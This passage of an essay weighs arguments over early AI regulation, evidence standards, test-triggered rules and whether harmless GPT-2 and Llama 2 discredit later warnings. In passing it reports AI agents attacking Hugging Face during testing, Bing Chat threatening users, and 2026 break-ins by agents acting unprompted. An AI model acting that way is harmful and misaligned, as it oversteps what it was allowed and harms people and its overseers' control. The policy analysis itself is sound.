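Some supporters say the early rules were aimed at later models, which assumes that nobody thought the 2023-generation models were dangerous. The hindsight reply assumes that nobody knew those models were safe. Critics can fairly object when someone switches between these claims, because if advocates were sure a model was harmless, uncertainty gave them no reason to cover it.

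The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A person can think a model is probably safe and still worry about the small chance that it isn't, just as most people with smoke alarms don't expect a fire. But the more confident supporters were that GPT-4 was safe, the less a rule could cost and still be worth applying to it. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure that a model could not cause a catastrophe could not consistently have supported the $100 million rule to prevent a $10 billion loss.

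The two replies fit together best when they apply to different models or different rules. Supporters of Biden's order and SB 1047 can say that they were preparing for later models. The EU's threshold did cover GPT-4, so the natural defence there is that the model's harmlessness was known only afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues combined the two replies in this way in 2023. They described existing models as apparently safe and the next generation as uncertain, and directed their proposals mainly at the next generation.

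Neither reply does much to justify the lowest limits that advocacy groups suggested. Some of those limits would have covered GPT-3, which was not a future danger and was fairly well understood.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

If legislators must judge by the evidence available, they also have to decide how much of it to demand. On 24 September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because otherwise a major law could do more harm than good. They also complained that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the AI Act.

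They thought current models might not have devastating consequences, but that much riskier ones were likely soon. They wanted research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers, perhaps a register of capable models, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. However, their statement did not define "highly committal", so it is unclear whether the phrase covered a reporting rule, SB 1047 or only a ban.

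*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the information and publish what suits them. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise businesses not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent might use the documents in court. A lack of recorded dangers is therefore poor evidence of safety when nobody has to record them.

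Casper and his co-authors also pointed out that a good record can mislead people about unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments,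 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

By this account, some early rules needed less evidence to justify them than others. Biden's order was almost entirely process regulation. SB 1047 combined process duties, such as written plans and audits, with a substantive ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Licensing is substantive, so even Casper and colleagues do not rule out the objection that its supporters in 2023 lacked the evidence for it.

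They are less convincing when they treat process rules as having almost no downside. Registration costs little, but independent assessments and continuous monitoring take money and skilled staff, and paperwork that no official reads produces no useful knowledge. They answer the fear that reporting leads to heavier regulation by saying that legislators would then be acting on what they had learned. That is a good answer if the information is what persuades legislators, but an agency might also expand its powers for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

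Much of their paper compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which emphasised scientific doubt to delay regulation. They also criticise Bommasani and colleagues because five of the 17 had business affiliations that the statement did not disclose. The affiliations are worth knowing about, but they do not make the argument wrong. The historical comparison also relies on hindsight, which is the flaw that the hindsight reply warns against. The dangers of tobacco and climate change proved real, so demands for more evidence now look foolish. A fair test would also include warnings about harms that did not occur.

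The two groups disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Both want developers to disclose more, and want stronger evidence for heavier restrictions. They differ mainly on what legislators should do while they wait for that evidence. Casper and colleagues have the better case on reporting, because voluntary disclosure had left outsiders knowing so little about GPT-4.

### Rules that depend on test results

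A possible compromise is to write the restriction in advance but apply it only if a model shows a dangerous ability. Bommasani and colleagues suggested something similar, a "blueprint" that would match particular capabilities or harms to policy responses. Soon after the veto, an article in the newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembled the "if-then commitments" that the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky and others had developed. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer must ensure that even a determined user cannot get that advice from it and protect its weights against terrorists.

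People who disagree about the risk can accept the same rule, because developers pay only for planning and testing if the dangerous ability never appears. Suppose, again as an invented example, that testing costs $5 million, the restrictions cost $100 million, and a model has a 5 percent chance of triggering them. The expected cost is $5 million + 0.05 × $100 million, or $10 million. If the rule still removed a fifth of the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe, it would break even at a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 5 percent for the unconditional rule. Such a rule would probably have required some tests of Llama 2 and then let Meta release it.

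The commitments need to be enforced, and Transformer describes three options: companies can make voluntary promises, the law can require companies to write their own commitments and keep them, or the government can write the commitments itself. SB 1047 took the second approach. The article favored it because companies under competitive pressure will break voluntary promises, and officials did not yet know enough to write detailed triggers into law.

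Testing is the weak point. If tests missed half of the dangerous models, the rule in the example would remove only a tenth of the risk, and its break-even probability would double to 1 percent. The unexpected capabilities problem makes such misses likely, because testers look for abilities they have already thought of. Testing can itself be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a rule that applies only after the results are in gives no protection before then.

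Legislators would also have to decide what counts as a positive result. OpenAI's trial with biologists was inconclusive, so a rule that required proof of danger would not have restricted GPT-4. A stricter rule could apply whenever a developer cannot rule out the danger, which was Anthropic's position on Claude Opus 4. Under that rule, the same trial might have been enough to restrict GPT-4.

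## Whether harmless models discredit later warnings

The last step of the critics' argument is that people should give less weight to warnings about the next model because advocates warned about earlier models that turned out to be harmless. Sceptics often call this the problem of crying wolf, and one of their usual examples dates from four years before GPT-4.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of English in a similar style, but held back the full version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream*, the company feared that people would use the model to generate false messages in bulk, so it planned a staged release. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

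Critics point out that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous for the public, released it anyway, and nothing much happened. The staged release can't explain the good outcome, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. OpenAI's warning was also about GPT-2 itself and not only its successors, so it could be tested, and as far as anyone knows it was wrong. But OpenAI's stated fear was a flood of false text, not mass casualties, so the case is a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe. It shows that a company overestimated how useful its model would be to propagandists.

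Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss GPT-2 with other researchers. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, attended for Google because he thought the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was correct about GPT-2, which by his account harmed no one, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", which he considers worse than being wrong for the right ones. GPT-2 was harmless only because it was incompetent, and he thinks the people who worried about what such tools might do in future had the better argument.

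Carlini wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, so he was not a neutral observer, but his distinction is useful. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm, that safety ends when somebody builds a stronger one. Stronger models may also be safe, though, if the reason is that propagandists never lacked text or that making a weapon takes a laboratory. Critics who cite GPT-2 or Llama 2 therefore need to say why those models were safe. OpenAI's own tests suggest that even GPT-4 was safe in large part because it was weak.

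### The patient who keeps raising the dose

Scott Alexander made a similar point with a medical example, published by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast in December 2024. A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against taking more, but the patient takes 250 mg without harm, and later 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

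Each of the doctor's warnings meant only that the dose might kill, and a dose that proves safe doesn't refute that. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, warning that it may happen now "doesn't count as a failed prediction". His example also offers an answer to Krishnan's complaint that the danger line is always a bit higher than today's models. A doctor who doesn't know the fatal dose can reasonably set the limit at the highest dose that has proved safe, and raise it each time a higher dose proves safe.

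However, the example relies on the doctor and the reader both knowing that a fatal dose exists, because every drug is poisonous in a large enough quantity. Critics and supporters of the early rules disagree about whether AI has anything equivalent. Someone could use the doctor's words to defend superstitious warnings too, such as telling the patient that walking under a second ladder might be fatal, and then a third.

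Alexander also leaves out the drug's benefit. If 250 mg would have relieved the patient's pain, a doctor who forbade it would have done harm, even if the warning was honest. His example is therefore a much better defense of people who said that a model might be dangerous than of people who wanted the law to keep it off the market.

### The charge of crying wolf

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, has said that people are starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world. The writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse replied to this criticism and to the broader one that people have always expected new technology to bring disaster.

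On the broader charge, she looked for earlier panics and found real ones, but hardly any in which experts expected the end of the world. Victorian doctors thought the motion of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers came to fear overhead electric wires after a lineman died on them in public view. When a few people claimed the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists contradicted them. But many AI experts are themselves worried about AI, which is some evidence of danger.

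Hastings-Woodhouse treats the year 2000 computer bug separately, because programmers spent years fixing it before the date arrived. The warning wasn't necessarily false just because little went wrong after all that work. Defenders of the early AI warnings can't similarly say that precautions kept Llama 2 from causing harm, since anyone could remove its safeguards.

She then asked on Twitter for examples of specific AI catastrophe predictions that had failed. Nobody sent one that met her standard, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and she acknowledged that her followers leaned towards her side. Some replies cited proposals for regulation, such as The Future Society's category for models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. She thought that limit was a mistake because developers had already released models above it, but she argued that wanting to regulate a model is different from predicting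 that it will cause a disaster if left unregulated. She was more inclined to believe an accusation that StopAI had said every model above 10²³ FLOP risked sudden human extinction, though she could not verify it.

A proposal gives some evidence of what its author believes, even though it isn't a prediction. Wanting a burdensome rule for a model makes sense only if the chance of harm seems high enough to justify it. Some advocates had another reason to set a low limit. The Center for AI Policy, for example, wanted a safety margin. But if an advocate proposed a rule because they thought models like GPT-3 were themselves likely to be dangerous, the good record of those models counts against the advocate's judgement, even though no stated forecast failed.

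### Warnings that cannot fail

Critics can also reply that the lack of failed predictions is the problem. If people warn of a danger without saying when it will arrive or what kind of model will bring it, no number of harmless models can count against the warning. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes much of this. She discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, who thinks an AI system could start improving itself rapidly at any point but refuses to predict when. She accepts that people have every right to be suspicious of a disaster that can be postponed forever.

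An undated warning can still be true. A geologist can't say what year the Yellowstone volcano will next erupt, but can point to its past eruptions. People have to judge an undated warning by that kind of evidence, because the forecaster has no record of predictions to check.

Warnings based on secret evidence create the same difficulty. In an online discussion of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, one participant claimed to report to the federal government on the risks of such models. This person wrote that even Llama 2 was dangerous, but that publishing the details would help people do harm. Another participant found this hard to believe because millions of people had already experimented with Llama 2. The claim could be true, but outsiders should give it little weight because they cannot test it.

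Some people say what would prove them wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the safety movement cried wolf. *Public Weights?*, a blog post about the danger of open-weight models, accepted that Llama 2 might not make an attack easier, but said that such models would probably make one significantly easier "within the next few years". It also included a guess that people without a language model would do quite a bit worse in a test than people with one, although a prediction market put the chance at only 17 percent. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in their own experiments, which suggests that the market was closer.

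Carlini ties his worries to levels of capability instead of dates. He thought criminals could run email fraud on a huge scale with models not much better than those of March 2025, but that models would have to be quite a bit better to cause mass unemployment. Readers can then check whether a new model has reached each level and whether the harm followed.

Advocates have a political reason to avoid this kind of precision. Hastings-Woodhouse advised them to emphasise their uncertainty, and one reader replied that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. That may be true, but an advocate who sounds certain to win a vote can't later claim to have said only that something might happen.

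### The forecast about Llama 2

Jeffrey Ladish gave one of the few warnings that named a model and put a dollar figure on the damage. According to 1a3orn, Ladish thought that Llama 2 could cause millions of dollars of damage, and that it was more likely to cause over $1 billion than under $1 million.

1a3orn paraphrases this forecast, but he quotes Ladish calling on the government to prevent the release of "a LLaMA 2", which suggests that Ladish wrote those words before the model came out in July 2023. The first LLaMA had leaked that March, and The Verge reported that Ladish responded by warning of spam and phishing. The dollar figures may therefore have referred to either the leaked model or its successor. Either way, Ladish was probably thinking at least partly of ordinary online crime.

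Narayanan and Kapoor made the opposite forecast after the leak. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they argued that spammers can easily write messages but struggle to find the few people who will fall for them. Some spammers, they wrote, deliberately make their messages unconvincing so that only the most gullible reply. Narayanan and Kapoor added that they could be wrong and that everyone should defer to the evidence of misuse.

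Ladish's forecast allowed for a wide range of outcomes. He thought damage above $1 billion was more likely than damage below $1 million, so he must have given the lower range a probability of less than 50 percent. But he could have thought both outcomes unlikely, so a total of $50 million, for example, would not have contradicted him. Nobody knows the true total, because a fraudster has no reason to mention using Llama 2, and the losses would fall on many separate victims.

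Still, no public account links either model to anything near $1 billion of damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up better. If total damage was below $1 million, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 90 percent chance gave it at least 1.8 times the probability that Ladish did. That counts against his forecast, though one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's general ability.

In *30*, an April 2024 episode of his AI safety podcast, Daniel Filan (2024) asked Ladish what Llama 2 could do without its safeguards. Ladish said it would answer any question but was "just not that smart", so it was not much help with a lot of things. He agreed that researchers should measure marginal risk. He also discussed Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He said he would have predicted a much higher death toll if he had known only how much money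 and scientific training the cult had.

Another of Ladish's forecasts in the interview looks better. He expected AI systems to play a growing role in hacking, and was much more confident of this than of growing danger from biology. His reason was that attackers can test software cheaply and see the results quickly. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit this forecast, although he had mainly described criminals using AI as a tool, whereas the agents attacked without anyone asking them to.

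### What three safe generations show

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how far a run of harmless models should change someone's mind. In this case, the person assigns each possibility a probability, removes the possibilities that events have ruled out, and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 100 percent.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI models never become dangerous. They divide the other 50 percent equally among the next ten generations of models, so each has a 5 percent chance of being the first dangerous one. Suppose also that a dangerous generation would make itself known. Three generations then pass safely, which rules out 15 percent of the original possibilities and leaves 85 percent:

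chance that danger ever comes = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41 percent

chance that the next generation is dangerous = 0.05 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 5.9 percent.

After three safe generations, the probability that danger will ever come has fallen from 50 percent to about 41 percent, but the probability that it will come in the fourth generation has risen from 5 percent to about 5.9 percent. The three safe generations are evidence against danger coming early. They don't help anyone choose between "never" and "in the fourth generation", because both implied that the first three would be safe, so "never" is still ten times as likely as "in the fourth generation", as it was at the beginning.

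Critics can therefore accurately cite the record as a reason to doubt the whole idea of danger, and supporters can accurately cite it as a reason to treat the fourth generation with slightly more caution than the first. If nine generations in a row proved safe, the estimated probability that danger will ever come would drop to about 9 percent. After a tenth it would be zero, so someone who commits to a schedule like this also commits to a point at which they will admit they were wrong.

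The result depends heavily on what a person believed at the start.

| Starting belief | Danger ever comes: before and after three safe generations | Next generation is dangerous: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that danger comes, spread evenly over ten generations | 50%, then 41% | 5%, then 5.9% |
| 90% that danger comes, spread evenly over ten generations | 90%, then 86% | 9%, then 12% |
| 10% that danger comes, spread evenly over ten generations | 10%, then 7% | 1%, then 1.0% |
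| 50% that danger comes, probably soon: 25% for the first generation, 12.5% for the second, and so on | 50%, then 11% | 25%, then 5.6% |
| 50% that every generation carries the same 10% risk, and 50% that none carries any | 50%, then 42% | 5%, then 4.2% |

People who were already almost certain of danger, or of safety, hardly change their minds, which helps explain why the record of the 2023-generation models has settled so few arguments. But someone who expected danger almost immediately has to revise their view substantially, and critics can fairly accuse them of raising a false alarm.

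In the last row, each generation of models is like another throw of the same dice, so a run of safe generations makes the next one look safer. Statisticians make a similar assumption when they calculate an upper limit on risk from a clean record. This assumption is reasonable if the danger depends mainly on whether some rare attacker happens to try, but not if it depends on models reaching a level of ability that none has reached before, because then the earlier generations never really had a chance of causing the harm.

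The calculation also assumes that people would notice a dangerous generation. If they would miss it half the time, three apparently safe generations lower the first person's belief in danger only to about 46 percent. That figure includes an 8 percent chance that one of the three was already dangerous.

### The forecaster and the next model

So far the calculation has used only the models' record as evidence. A forecaster's warning adds evidence, and its value depends on how often that forecaster also warns about harmless models.

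After three safe generations, the first person in the table gives the next one a 5.9 percent chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 16. Suppose a forecaster warns about 90 percent of dangerous generations and 30 percent of harmless ones. A warning from this forecaster is three times as likely if the generation is dangerous, so it raises the odds to 3 to 16, a probability of about 16 percent. If a forecaster warns about every generation, the warnings provide no information and the probability stays at 5.9 percent. A critic who has good reason to ignore that forecaster still has to address that 5.9 percent risk.

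Supporters of the early rules have to apply the same standard to successful warnings. Someone who warns about every model will eventually be right without having shown any skill. The break-ins of 2026 count in favor of people who said that more capable systems might escape human control, but they don't improve the record of anyone who expected great damage from Llama 2.

Tests of a new model are better evidence of its dangers than anyone's reputation. In 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public. About two months later it released Fable 5, which it advertised as a version of Mythos with elaborate safeguards, as Gizmodo recounts. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to be wary of Anthropic's warning. But OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2 in 2019 was no evidence of what another company's model could do seven years later, which only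 testing could show.
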